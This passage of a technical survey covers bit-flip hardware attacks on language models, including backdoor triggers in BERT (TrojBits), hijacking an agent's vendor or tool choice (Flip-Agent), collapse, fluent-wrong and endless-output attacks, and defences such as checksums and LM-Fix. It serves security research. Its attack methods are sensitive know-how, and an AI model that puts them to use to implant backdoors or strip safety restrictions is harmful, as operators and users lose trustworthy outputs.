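Attackers can implant a trigger by training a model on poisoned examples, but bit flips let them do it after deployment. *TBT* (2019) claims to be the first attack to do so by changing a few weights in a finished network. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, carried out a complete attack of this kind on real hardware, again with an image classifier. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, then reduced the number of flips to one with ONEFLIP, which works on image classifiers with full-precision weights. On average, 99.6% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06%. A companion attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* does the same for quantised models.

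Roy and colleagues' objection about unwanted flips applies even to attacks that need only one flip, or one per memory page. Text models may also be harder to attack than image classifiers. An attacker can often adjust an image trigger, which is a pattern of pixels, to suit the chosen flips, but a text trigger has to consist of words. If the attacker cannot edit the input, those words have to occur in it naturally.

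In *TrojBits* (2023), Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues implanted triggers in BERT and XLNet, two Transformer language models whose base versions have roughly 110 million parameters. All the tasks were classification, so the models generated no text. They labelled film reviews as positive or negative, messages as offensive or not, and news stories as belonging to one of four topics.

TrojBits changes only the embeddings of rare fragments such as "cf" and "mb", which serve as triggers. A model looks up a token's embedding only when that token occurs, so these changes don't affect other text. The attacker first tunes the embeddings on a copy of the model until it assigns the desired label to text containing a trigger. A pruning step then reduces the number of bit flips by replacing several small bit changes in a weight with one larger change that has nearly the same effect.

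| Task and model | Trigger words | Weights changed | Flips | Triggered texts given the attacker's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, BERT | 1 | 64 | 141 | 94.6% |
| Offensive messages, BERT | 3 | 192 | 504 | 95.0% |
| News topics, BERT | 2 | 128 | 429 | 94.8% |
| News topics, XLNet base | 1 | 64 | 90 | 100% |
| Film reviews, XLNet large | 2 | 128 | 233 | 100% |

Before the attack, BERT gave the attacker's label to about 7% of the triggered reviews. The attack did not change accuracy on normal texts. An earlier attack, TrojText, used a sentence structure as its trigger and lowered BERT's accuracy on reviews from 92.3% to 89.8%, because BERT processes ordinary sentences with the same weights as triggered ones.

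The isolation is less complete in everyday use than in the test. BERT's tokeniser splits the Arabic name "Mnassar" into pieces that begin with "mn", which is one of the triggers. Al Ghanim and colleagues see this as a way to hide a trigger in a text. A user could also set off the attack by accident by mentioning somebody's name.

They call the attack hardware-aware because each trigger's altered weights fit into 64 neighbouring bytes, the amount a processor moves to and from memory at once. They did not test it with Rowhammer, and the compact layout would make such a test harder. On film reviews, BERT needed 141 flips among the 512 bits of one such block, but if 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, fewer than one block in four contains even one bit that can flip.

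### Flip-Agent and the steps of a task

*Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attack surfaces in an agent, the final result and the choice of tool. In an attack on the final result, a user asks for sneakers and the agent recommends the attacker's chosen brand. The trigger may be a word in the user's request or in the input to a later step, such as a brand name in a list of products. In an attack on the choice of tool, the agent searches one shop's platform instead of another's but is supposed to give the same recommendation as before, so the user sees nothing unusual while the attacker collects the traffic.

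Because the triggers are ordinary words from the task, the attacker does not need to control anyone's input, and the attack affects everyone who shops for sneakers.

The search focuses on the step where the trigger appears, because later steps build on that step's output. The loss has four parts. The main part rewards the attacker's tokens when the trigger is present, and the second penalises any change in the output when it is absent. The third increases the model's attention to the trigger, which might otherwise have too little effect in a long input. The fourth keeps the text after the forced words in its original format so that the next step can still use it. The search repeatedly tests bit flips in the 50 weights with the steepest loss gradients and keeps the best one, up to a total of 50 flips.

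Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8-bit weights on each attack surface. They used a simulated web shop to test attacks on the final result and a collection of tool-use tasks to test attacks on the choice of tool.

| Place of the trigger | What the attacker controls | Success when the trigger is present | Final results that stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | Recommended vendor | 92.6% to 99.2% | 90% to 100% |
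| Input to a later step | Recommended vendor | 22.2% to 94.4% | 75% to 95% |
| Input to the step that picks a tool | Tool the agent calls | 67.3% to 100% | 90% to 98% |

In the first two rows, the last column covers only tasks without the trigger. Triggers in later steps worked least reliably, with an average success rate of about 52%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to longer inputs. In one model, the input to a later step could be more than seven times as long as the user's request. Long documents might weaken a trigger in a translation model in the same way.

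These figures are less certain because Wang and colleagues do not report how often the intact agents would have picked the attacker's vendor or tool anyway, or how many test prompts they used. All of Flip-Agent's web-shop figures for unchanged results are multiples of 5%, as they would be with only 20 prompts. If there were 20, a score of 95% means that one result changed, and the true rate could be as low as 75%. Wang and colleagues also report that removing the attention term lowers the success rate in all six models. The six figures they give are identical to those for Flip-S, a rival attack, in another table, so one set is probably a copying error.

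### Comparing the attacks

Evaluations of these attacks measure collateral damage in different ways. The TFL evaluation uses scores on general tests, which cover a wide range of abilities but can hide changes that cancel out or affect only a few questions. The Flip-Agent evaluation counts how many results stay the same, which catches every change but covers only one kind of task. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In the router test by Sun and colleagues, for example, many translations changed but BLEU hardly fell. A convincing test for translation would use both measures and include sentences close to the targeted ones.

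| Attack | Inputs affected | Control over the output | Flips | Collateral damage | Hardware test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMT-Stroke | All | A whole sentence, word for word | 39 to 79 | Nearly total | Measured which positions can flip on DDR3, then simulated the attack |
| TFL | Two particular questions | Keywords in the answer | 3 to 14 for plausible answers, 32 for unrelated ones | TriviaQA 19 to 39 points below another team's baseline | Describes Rowhammer flips on DDR3, but model scores probably come from software |
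| TrojBits | Texts with a rare trigger word | One of two or four labels | 90 to 504 | None measured | None |
| Flip-Agent | Requests or steps with a common trigger word | Choice of vendor or tool | Up to 50 | Up to 25% of other results changed | None |

TFL needs the fewest bit flips, but its goal is easier than that of NMT-Stroke, which must get every token of a sentence right. None of the attacks controls a whole sentence for only a small set of selected inputs. An attack that changes one chosen passage and leaves the rest of the translation correct would have to do both.

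Guo and colleagues claim that TFL is the first targeted bit-flip attack on a large language model. The claim covers only attacks that produce behaviour the attacker specifies for selected prompts, so NMT-Stroke and the single-class attack of Almalky and colleagues, which affect every input, are not counterexamples. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) claims that a single flip can cause "controllable and stealthy" bad behaviour in a language model, but that behaviour is a type of failure, not an answer the attacker chose for a particular question.

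PrisonBreak, a 2024 attack that removes a model's safety restrictions, comes closer to TFL. It changes the response to harmful requests and leaves most other abilities intact, but the attacker does not choose the text. TrojBits, which Guo and colleagues do not cite, is the most serious challenge to their claim that TFL was first. It produced a chosen output for selected inputs in a Transformer language model three years before TFL. Their claim holds only if "large language model" means a model that generates text and has billions of parameters. By that definition, TFL appears to be the first attack to force a chosen answer to a chosen question.

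## Making the output wrong, meaningless or endless

Most bit-flip attacks on language models do not aim for any particular text. Some make the model collapse, so that a user sees gibberish or one phrase over and over. Others cause fluent errors, which are readable but wrong answers. A few make the output endless, so that the answer may begin normally but the model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit. These attacks can often use fewer flips than attacks that aim for one chosen sentence, because far more changes to the weights would achieve their goal. Guo and colleagues needed 3 to 14 flips to force plausible false answers with TFL, but usually only one to make a model collapse with their earlier attack, SBFA.

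### Collapse after a few flips

*AttentionBreaker* (2024) uses an evolutionary search, GenBFA, to choose which bits to flip. The search starts with bits in weights that seem important, then repeatedly varies and recombines sets of these bits, keeping the sets that do the most damage. In an 8-bit version of LLaMA-3-8B, flipping three bits reduced MMLU accuracy from 67% to 0% and raised perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000.

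MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score of 0% suggests that the model no longer names any of the four options, which is a more severe failure than losing knowledge.

*SBFA* looks for a single bit flip that pushes accuracy below chance while keeping the altered weight within its layer's normal range. The tests covered seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero, from 53–77% on MMLU and 83–96% on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative.

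The INT8 results depend on which weights the attacker may change. The software that converts these models to INT8 leaves small groups of weights, such as those for normalisation, in floating point. One flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test when the search could also change these floating-point weights, but in only 11 when it was limited to integer weights. In the other three, Qwen3-4B needed three flips on the film reviews, and Gemma3-12B needed five on MMLU and seven on the reviews.

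In the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B, the search found 52 bits that could each ruin the MMLU score alone, but it found at most two among the integer weights of any model. A Rowhammer attacker with 52 options is much more likely to find one that coincides with a weak memory cell. The paper measured the scores on only 100 examples, but a fall from 70% to zero is far too large to be chance. It also reports the best of three runs, so an attacker should not expect every search to find a single flip that does this much damage.

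### Flipping signs without any data

These searches need example texts and a lot of computation. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both by flipping the sign bits of the largest weights in the early layers. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2|w|, so the largest weights change most. If the loss has about the same curvature around each weight, the damage grows with w². A second version runs the model once on random tokens and also takes the gradients into account.

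They tested three models on 50 maths problems, choosing bits from the first five blocks of layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Largest weights only | With one pass on random tokens | Random sign flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% after 2 flips | 0% after 4 | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 84% after 30 flips | 4% after 28 | 80% after 100 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94% | 0% after 32 flips | 0% after 17 | 92% after 100 |

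The two-flip result in the paper's abstract is the most extreme of the three. The best choice of layers also varied between models. With every layer available, Qwen3-4B fell to zero after 14 flips, but the other two models became harder to damage. An attacker who cannot run the model could not know which choice suits it.

The two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, were in two different experts. That is surprising because Sun and colleagues had found that this design made translation more tolerant of random faults. Galil and colleagues suggest that tokens processed by a damaged expert, including those in the prompt, pass the error to later tokens through attention. In a separate test with one exponent flip, the model's answer was gibberish from the first token, although its first several tokens did not use the damaged expert.

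The broken model sometimes produced grammatical sentences instead of gibberish. After two sign flips, it repeated a sentence offering to help with the solution, and after four it kept introducing itself as a student. A user would notice the repetition at once.

Attacks on the top exponent bits required almost no selection of which bit to flip. One chosen flip reduced each of the three models to zero, and one random flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. This agrees with the results on OPUS-MT.

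Galil and colleagues also attacked BERT and two related encoders, which resemble the encoder half of a translation model. They report average relative losses of 70% to 83% on classification tasks, which may show serious damage, but the size of the losses is hard to explain. BERT's accuracy on QNLI, a task with two possible answers, reportedly fell by 79.8% from 90.43%, which would leave about 18%. Even a model that always gave the same answer should get about half the questions right if the two answers are equally common.

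### How often one flip is enough

Wang, Larson and colleagues tested single flips more systematically. They used five published ways of ranking bits on three models and took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each. They then flipped these bits one at a time in INT8 weights, restoring the model after every test. They left out SBFA's method, the embeddings and the output head.

For each set of 64 flips, the table shows how many raised perplexity to at least 1,000 and how many made the model start its answers to more than half of 1,140 MMLU questions with the same token.

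| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 / 53 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 32 |
| Bit-Flip Attack | 2 / 18 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 13 |
| Invisible Hands | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, largest weights | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, with one pass | 5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 9 |

Of the 960 flips, 130 raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, and 109 of those came from AttentionBreaker's ranking. The same ranking found no harmful flips in Gemma-2-2B. These results do not refute SBFA, because it looks for the single worst bit, while the five methods here mostly rank bits for attacks that combine several flips. They show that even a highly ranked bit is often harmless by itself, and that a result on one model is weak evidence about another. Gemma3-12B was also the hardest INT8 model for SBFA to attack. Wang, Larson and colleagues suspect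 that differences in activation outliers partly explain Gemma's resistance, but they did not test this.

Their accuracy figures can understate the damage. On Llama-2-7B, 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips lowered MMLU accuracy by less than half, but the undamaged model scored only 47.1%, so even a fall to pure guessing would be a relative loss of 47%. For at least 60 of those flips, 90% or more of the model's first tokens were not A, B, C or D. The accuracy score must therefore compare only the probabilities of the four letters and ignore the text the model would write. A ruined model can get 25% with this scoring and 0% when it has to write the answer.

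The same bits did more visible damage when answers were open-ended. Wang, Larson and colleagues flipped the corresponding bits in models that answer questions about images, with Llama-2-7B as their language component. All 64 of AttentionBreaker's flips lowered accuracy by at least half, without a new search. This supports the finding by Almalky and colleagues that a model's weak points can survive further training.

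### One answer for many questions

Some flips changed the pattern of answers without much effect on accuracy. With the Bit-Flip Attack ranking on Llama-2-7B, at least 14 flips made one answer account for more than half of all answers while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. When one answer dominated, it was usually "A".

This need not reduce accuracy much, because the undamaged model was already wrong on more than half of the questions, and changing one wrong letter to another does not lower the score. If each letter is correct a quarter of the time, a model that answers "A" on 55% of the questions could still score up to 70%. However, the paper does not report how often the undamaged model gave its most common answer. The harmless flips suggest that this share was at most half, but if it was already 48%, a flip that raised it to 52% would count as dominance without changing much.

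An average score can therefore fail to show that a model has begun to ignore its input. NMT-Stroke is the extreme case of this in translation. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, at least 31 flips halved accuracy without making any one answer dominate.

Dominance also helps to explain the word "steering" in the title of *Invisible Hands*. In their targeted test, Almalky and colleagues steer models toward a single answer, "C", on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They do not steer a conversation or choose a sentence. The success rate rose from 25.3% to 100% after two flips in LLaMA2-7B, from 26.05% to 90.14% after ten in Llama3-8B, and from 16.9% to 90.14% after four in Mistral-7B.

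Even this result is ambiguous. The paper's formula describes a model that answers "C" to everything, but the paper defines success as the model's error rate on questions whose correct answer is the target. By that definition, a model that answered "A" to everything would also score 100%. The starting value of 16.9% fits the definition better than the formula, because it is a plausible error rate for an undamaged model but low for the share of "C" answers when there are four options. The targeted attack also used the test questions to choose which bits to change, so the paper's claim to need no data applies only to the untargeted version.

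The untargeted version of the attack caused collapse with at most 16 bit flips on the generative tests in INT8 and 1 to 24 in INT4, a format with four bits per weight. In INT4, one flip raised Llama2-7B's perplexity from 13.8 to 665 and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 39.5% to 23.5%. Mistral-7B took 24 flips and reached a perplexity of only 139.

### Fluent but wrong answers

Operators will soon switch off a model that writes gibberish, so Xu and colleagues designed SilentStriker to make answers wrong but keep them readable. Raising the loss on correct answers, the obvious approach, also raises perplexity and makes the text incoherent.

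Their solution is to lower the probability of only the words that carry the answer. For "What is the tallest mountain in the world?", these include "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas", while words such as "the" and "in" remain available for building sentences. The search minimises

L = (Σᵢ Σₜ p(t | x, i))² + perplexity,

where t runs over the keyword tokens and i over the positions in the answer. If the keyword probabilities add up to 5 over the whole answer, the first term is 25, and reducing the sum to 1 lowers the term to 1. The paper does not specify which text the perplexity term measures. If it is the original answer, the two terms conflict at every keyword, and the search has to find a compromise.

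Both terms proved necessary. On Llama-3.1-8B in INT8, the full attack reduced accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems to 7.6%. Without the perplexity term, accuracy fell to zero, but the text became unreadable. Without the keyword term, the model still solved 63.1% of the problems.

Xu and colleagues needed only two simple questions to guide the search, and 50 bit flips damaged all five models they tested in INT8. GPT-4o scored naturalness out of 100.

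| Model | GSM8K accuracy, before → after | Naturalness on GSM8K, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
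| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

Four of the five models lost 17 to 30 points of naturalness. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is true of their main example, Llama-3.1-8B, but that model started with the lowest score and lost the least. Their introduction gives its score after the attack as 61.1, but their table lists that score under a different attack, PrisonBreak.

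The instructions also tell GPT-4o to score as leniently as possible and to ignore whether the text is correct or coherent. One sample rating in the instructions gives 60 points to "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21." After the attack, every model in the table scored between 60 and 67, which shows that the output is not pure gibberish but does not establish that a person would find it normal.

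The printed examples give a similar impression. Asked for the first president of the United States, the attacked Llama-3.1-8B named Thomas Jefferson, which a careless reader might accept. Asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was hoping for an answer of around three numbers. Perhaps two of the 13 examples are believable mistakes, and most of the others are readable sentences that do not answer the question.

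SilentStriker also worked on models in FP4, a four-bit floating-point format, but it had to choose bits differently. In the version Xu and colleagues used, 0000 represents 0 and 0010 represents 8, so flipping a low bit can change a weight by a large amount, while flipping the top bit changes only its sign. Flipping 500 top bits had no noticeable effect, but flipping the bit that most changed each targeted weight lowered accuracy after 40 flips.

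### Output that does not stop

At each step, a model chooses between its end marker and every other token. Suppose an answer is complete and the end marker's score is 3 points above the next best token's, making it e³, or about 20, times as probable. If a bit flip lowers the end marker's score by 5, it becomes about seven times less probable than that token, and the model writes another word instead of stopping.

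*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowers the end marker's score by changing only that marker's weights in the output head. Its loss sums the end marker's probability over all the steps of an answer, and the search looks for the few bit flips that reduce this sum most. The paper reports endless output after one to four flips in each of ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, one flip made the answer to every test prompt run to the maximum length.

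This method can leave the beginning of an answer intact. The scores of all the other tokens stay the same, so their relative ranking does not change. If the model always picks the most probable token, its output will match the original word for word until the point where it should have stopped. Yan, Li and colleagues conclude that the text stays fluent and coherent, but their argument covers only the choice of the next token after a given text. It does not guarantee that the model will produce a sensible continuation once the answer is complete.

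Attackers lengthen a model's output to waste computing time and money. Some do this with specially written prompts, but then they pay for the long answers themselves. Flipping bits in the model's weights lengthens the answers everyone gets, and the users or the operator pay for them.

The Groundhog attack by Lin, Zheng and colleagues targets mixture-of-experts models. They compared how often each expert was active when the model produced the end marker and when it produced other tokens. For example, an expert active at 90% of endings and 5% of other positions would have a difference of 0.85. A few experts had large differences, and the attack flips bits in the router so that it stops choosing those experts. This makes the model less likely to produce the end marker.

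Lin, Zheng and colleagues increased output length by an average of 5,912% by switching off the experts directly rather than by flipping bits. They treat this as an upper bound for what bit flips can do. They tried direct deactivation on six models and bit flips on four of them.

The percentage also depends heavily on how short the original answers were. The team limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so an answer that grew by 5,912% had at most 17 tokens originally. In one model, answers to a news classification task grew by an average of about 38,000%, which is possible only if typical answers had two or three tokens. A person would notice a topic label followed by a thousand tokens of text, but a program that reads only the first word might not.

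### The evidence on translation

None of these evaluations includes a translation score. SBFA, AttentionBreaker and *Invisible Hands* rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, classification and perplexity, while Galil and colleagues used maths problems and text classification. SilentStriker used questions about passages, maths and general knowledge. The Groundhog tests include summarising conversations, which is closer to translation because the model has to turn one text into another.

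Collapse seems the most likely of these effects in a translation model, because Cai and colleagues had already caused it in OPUS-MT with single flips of the top exponent bit. It is less clear that one flip would be enough under SBFA's range rule. Sign flips might work better on T5 than on OPUS-MT, because T5 has some much larger weights, but nobody appears to have tried Galil and colleagues' sign-flip method on either model.

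SilentStriker provides the only direct example of a translation from an attacked model, and the error is obvious. Xu and colleagues asked the model to translate an English sentence about booking a flight to Paris into French. It replied in fluent English that it was 73 years old and had always wanted to fly to France. To go unnoticed, a translation error has to be in the right language and fit the surrounding text, and a naturalness score alone measures neither.

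Endless translations are plausible because translation models also rely on an end marker. Yan, Li and colleagues cite earlier work that used crafted inputs to slow translation. With a limit of 512 tokens, a 16-token translation could become 32 times as long. However, T5 and OPUS-MT also place an end marker after the source sentence. Because of their shared matrix, changing that marker's weights would also alter what the encoder reads, so the translation might go wrong before it should have stopped.

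## Defences and what each one protects

Every attack in the preceding sections has to change stored bits and keep them changed while the model runs. A defence that prevents or detects the change works the same way whether the attacker wants gibberish, a forced sentence or one false answer. A defence that only reduces the effect of a bit flip protects against fewer attacks, because its designers had to choose which effect to reduce, and they have mostly chosen model collapse.

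### Preventing flips

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is still the obvious first step for anyone running a translation service, because it forces an attacker to find rare combinations of weak cells, although Rowhammer attacks have got past it on several kinds of memory. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) point out in *LM-Fix* that multi-bit errors are becoming more common in DDR4 and that simple codes miss many of them. They mention the stronger Chipkill code as a better option.

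Refreshing the memory more often leaves an attacker less time to drain a cell. Targeted row refresh needs fewer extra refreshes because it detects rows with unusually many accesses and refreshes only their neighbours early. Guo and colleagues cite an attack, TRRespass, that bypassed targeted refresh on DDR4, and they regard both it and ECC as partial protection.

Cai and colleagues also consider enclaves such as Intel SGX, which keep a program's memory out of reach of other software on the machine. In 2021 they thought enclaves were too slow for large models, especially language models, because these need so much memory. They give no measurements for a translation model, and their judgement may be out of date.

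Blocking access to an enclave's memory does not stop Rowhammer, which changes memory without accessing it. If the hardware only encrypts the weights, a flip in the encrypted data typically scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can no longer choose the new value, so forcing the model to produce a particular sentence should become impractical. But a block of eight random BF16 weights would almost certainly contain an enormous one, so the model could still collapse. To prevent that, the enclave must also check that the memory is unchanged.

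### Reading all the weights again

An operator can compute a checksum from the clean weights, store it safely and recompute it while the model runs. A strong checksum detects a flip anywhere in the weights, including the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the output head.

The main cost is the time it takes to read the weights. A model with 8 billion BF16 weights occupies 16 GB. If the memory delivers 2,000 GB per second, roughly the speed of an A100 card, one full read takes

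16 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 0.008 seconds.

At 50 GB per second, a plausible speed for a desktop computer's main memory, it takes 0.32 seconds. Real times would be somewhat longer because the processor also has to compute the checksum.

A flip at a random moment goes undetected for half the interval between checks on average, and for the whole interval at worst. The last column of the table assumes a service that produces ten translations per second.

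| Time between checks | Share of time spent reading, at 2,000 GB per second | Share of time spent reading, at 50 GB per second | Translations exposed on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.013% | 0.53% | 300 |
| 10 seconds | 0.08% | 3.2% | 50 |
| 1 second | 0.8% | 32% | 5 |

The operator could avoid this exposure by holding each translation until the next check succeeds. With a check every second, users would wait an extra half second on average, and no translation from altered weights would reach them. This works because flips in memory persist. The checksum would not detect a temporary error in a calculation, because the stored weights would be unchanged.

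Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks are also safe because Rowhammer is slow, and cite a GPU attack that needed about 30 hours per memory bank. But most of that time is spent finding weak cells, which an attacker can do before touching the model. The flip has to happen in the fraction of a second between two memory refreshes. Frequent checks are more useful against attacks that need dozens of flips, such as NMT-Stroke, because they may detect the first few flips before the attacker finishes.

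Checksums also miss faults in the program that uses the weights. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory could replace the stored checksum as well as the weights, unless the operator keeps the checksum on another machine.

### RADAR and NeuroPots

RADAR, a defence from 2021, keeps a small signature for each group of weights. Its timing tests used image classifiers, but Liu and Chen tried it on language models with 512 INT8 weights per group and two bits per signature, which adds 0.049% to the storage. When a signature no longer matches, it switches off the whole group instead of restoring the original weights.

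That repair is reasonable when few groups are damaged, but the random-fault test flipped at least one bit in about 70% of the groups. RADAR ruined all four models in every trial, while the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4% of trials. Liu and Chen rightly caution that this extreme test is weak evidence of how well RADAR detects flips.

Two-bit signatures are also easy to evade. An attacker who knows the scheme can flip a second bit in the same group to restore the original signature. Liu and Chen did this for three single-bit faults that each ruin a model, and two flips were enough each time.

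RADAR slowed prompt processing by 2.2% to 4.9% and the generation of each new token by up to 131%. To generate a token, the model reads essentially all its weights, and this implementation reads them again for the signatures, so the time roughly doubles. Checking once per 200-token answer would add less than 1% to the response time. The figures come from a GPU implementation that Liu and Chen wrote for their comparison, and they don't reproduce the original paper's measurements.

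NeuroPots sets traps by boosting the signals of a few "honey neurons" so that a search for influential weights ranks the weights around them highly. The defender monitors only those weights and restores them from a clean copy if they change. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that this can bring a damaged model's accuracy back to 90%, and describes NeuroPots as a method for neural networks in general. A language model would need traps that suit the attack. TFL, for example, can confine its search to the output head, and traps in other layers would then miss it. Random faults would rarely hit the monitored weights, and an attacker who knew which weights were monitored could avoid them.

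### Running a fixed test input

LM-Fix detects changes by running the model on a fixed test input and checking whether the output vector exactly matches one the operator stored in advance. The method therefore relies on the same calculation giving identical results every time.

Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten models. Longer test inputs detected more of the flips because these inputs send a wider range of signals through the weights. The table gives the share of flips detected in five of the models.

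| Model and format | 1 test token | 10 test tokens | 200 test tokens | 1,000 test tokens | Slowdown with 200 | Slowdown with 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.05% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
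| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The LM-Fix paper's text gives a detection rate above 98% with 200 test tokens, but only one of the ten models reached that, and the average was about 95%. The missed flips were mostly in low-order bits and did not noticeably change perplexity. On Llama 3.2 3B, LM-Fix also detected every trial of two attacks that use 5 to 25 bit flips to remove a model's safety restrictions.

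The slowdowns are for answers of up to 200 tokens, with a check after every answer. A 20-token translation takes roughly a tenth as long to generate, so checking each one would slow generation by perhaps ten times the listed percentage. Checking a batch of translations at once would reduce the slowdown.

LM-Fix tests a model with a fixed input, so it can only check the weights that input uses. TrojBits changes weights such as the embedding of the word "cf". In a model with separate embeddings and output head, a test input without "cf" doesn't use that embedding, so LM-Fix would miss the change. In T5 and OPUS-MT, the output head uses the same embedding to compute the word's score, so LM-Fix could detect the change if its stored output vector contains the scores for the whole vocabulary. Most of the LM-Fix paper's descriptions suggest that it does, but one refers to the output of the final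 Transformer layer, which comes before the output head. If LM-Fix compares that vector instead, it would miss TFL's flips in the output head.

Unlike a checksum, LM-Fix should also detect many faults in the program code, because it runs the same calculations as the model's normal work.

LM-Fix can then repair the damage without reloading the model. For each layer, it stores the results of multiplying the weights by known test vectors. Comparing these with fresh results shows which rows and columns contain errors, and LM-Fix recovers the original weights by solving a set of linear equations. For example, if two weights a and b are damaged and the stored results are a + b = 12 and a + 2b = 19, then b must be 7 and a must be 5. LM-Fix treats the weights' bits as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer and uses 1.9% to 5% more memory. Repair was over 100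 times faster than reloading.

### Limiting abnormal values

Another approach is to leave the weights alone and correct abnormal values in the model's calculations. An older method, Ranger, records the normal range of each layer's values in advance and corrects anything outside it. Sun, Zhu and colleagues avoid the advance measurements in *FT2* by recording each layer's largest and smallest values while the model produces its first token. FT2 widens these limits by a fixed factor and applies them to all later tokens. If a layer's values ranged from −4 to 3 and the factor were 2, the limits would be −8 and 6, and a later value of 900 would be reduced to 6.

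FT2 protects only the layers that have no later scaling or activation step to contain their errors. In tests on seven models, it reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average and slowed the models by 3.42%. It needs at most 512 bytes of extra memory.

These tests covered temporary calculation errors and assumed that ECC protects the memory. A flipped weight is already present when the model produces its first token, so FT2 would record the abnormal values as normal and set its limits around them. Limits from a clean run would avoid this, but they would still allow the changes that NMT-Stroke and TFL make, since both attacks avoid extreme weights.

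FT2 also suits decoder-only models better than encoder-decoder models such as OPUS-MT and T5. A decoder-only model processes the entire prompt before producing its first token, which gives FT2 many values for setting its limits. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder finishes before the first token is produced, so the limits would come too late to protect it. The decoder starts from a single start token, which gives FT2 far fewer values to measure.

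Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, check matrix multiplications with a method called algorithm-based fault tolerance. If e is a column of ones, then

eᵀ(WX) = (eᵀW)X,

so the sum of the results must equal the column sums of W multiplied by X. For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X be the column (5, 6). The product is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The column sums of W are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If an error turns 39 into 47, the two totals disagree.

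ReaLM repeats a calculation only when the errors are large or frequent enough to matter. In simulations of chips running at reduced voltage, it cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 while using 1.42% more circuit area and 1.79% more power. It requires new circuits, so operators cannot add it to the GPUs they already have.

This check does not detect a flipped weight if the chip computes the column sums after the flip. If the 4 in W becomes 12, both totals are 104 and the check passes. Column sums saved from the clean weights would reveal the change, but Xie and colleagues assume that ECC protects memory.

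### Lowering the model's sensitivity

Forget and Rewire makes influential weights less important by spreading their contribution to the positions of weights that contribute almost nothing. In a simplified example, a weight of 0.8 becomes two weights of 0.4 that receive the same input, so flipping the sign of one changes the result by half as much as before. Karamat and colleagues put the performance loss at no more than 2%.

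Liu and Chen found Forget and Rewire less effective on language models. It prevented every failure in their random-fault test, but under a gradient-guided attack all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 46 flips. Without a defence, they did so after 2 to 18 flips. Generating tokens also took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long with Forget and Rewire, although a better implementation might reduce the slowdown.

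Liu and Chen's own defence, Rotated Robustness, targets the activation outliers that can magnify a small error in a weight. It multiplies a layer's inputs X by a matrix Q that rotates or reflects them, and stores the weights W in a correspondingly rotated form. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

XW = XQQᵀW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

so the layer's result stays the same apart from rounding.

With two channels, Q can be

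Q = (1/√2) × [1, 1; 1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose the inputs are 6 (an outlier) and 0.2, and the weights are 0.015 and 0.4. The original layer computes 6 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.17. After the rotation, the inputs are 4.38 and 4.10, the stored weights are 0.293 and −0.272, and the result is still 0.17.

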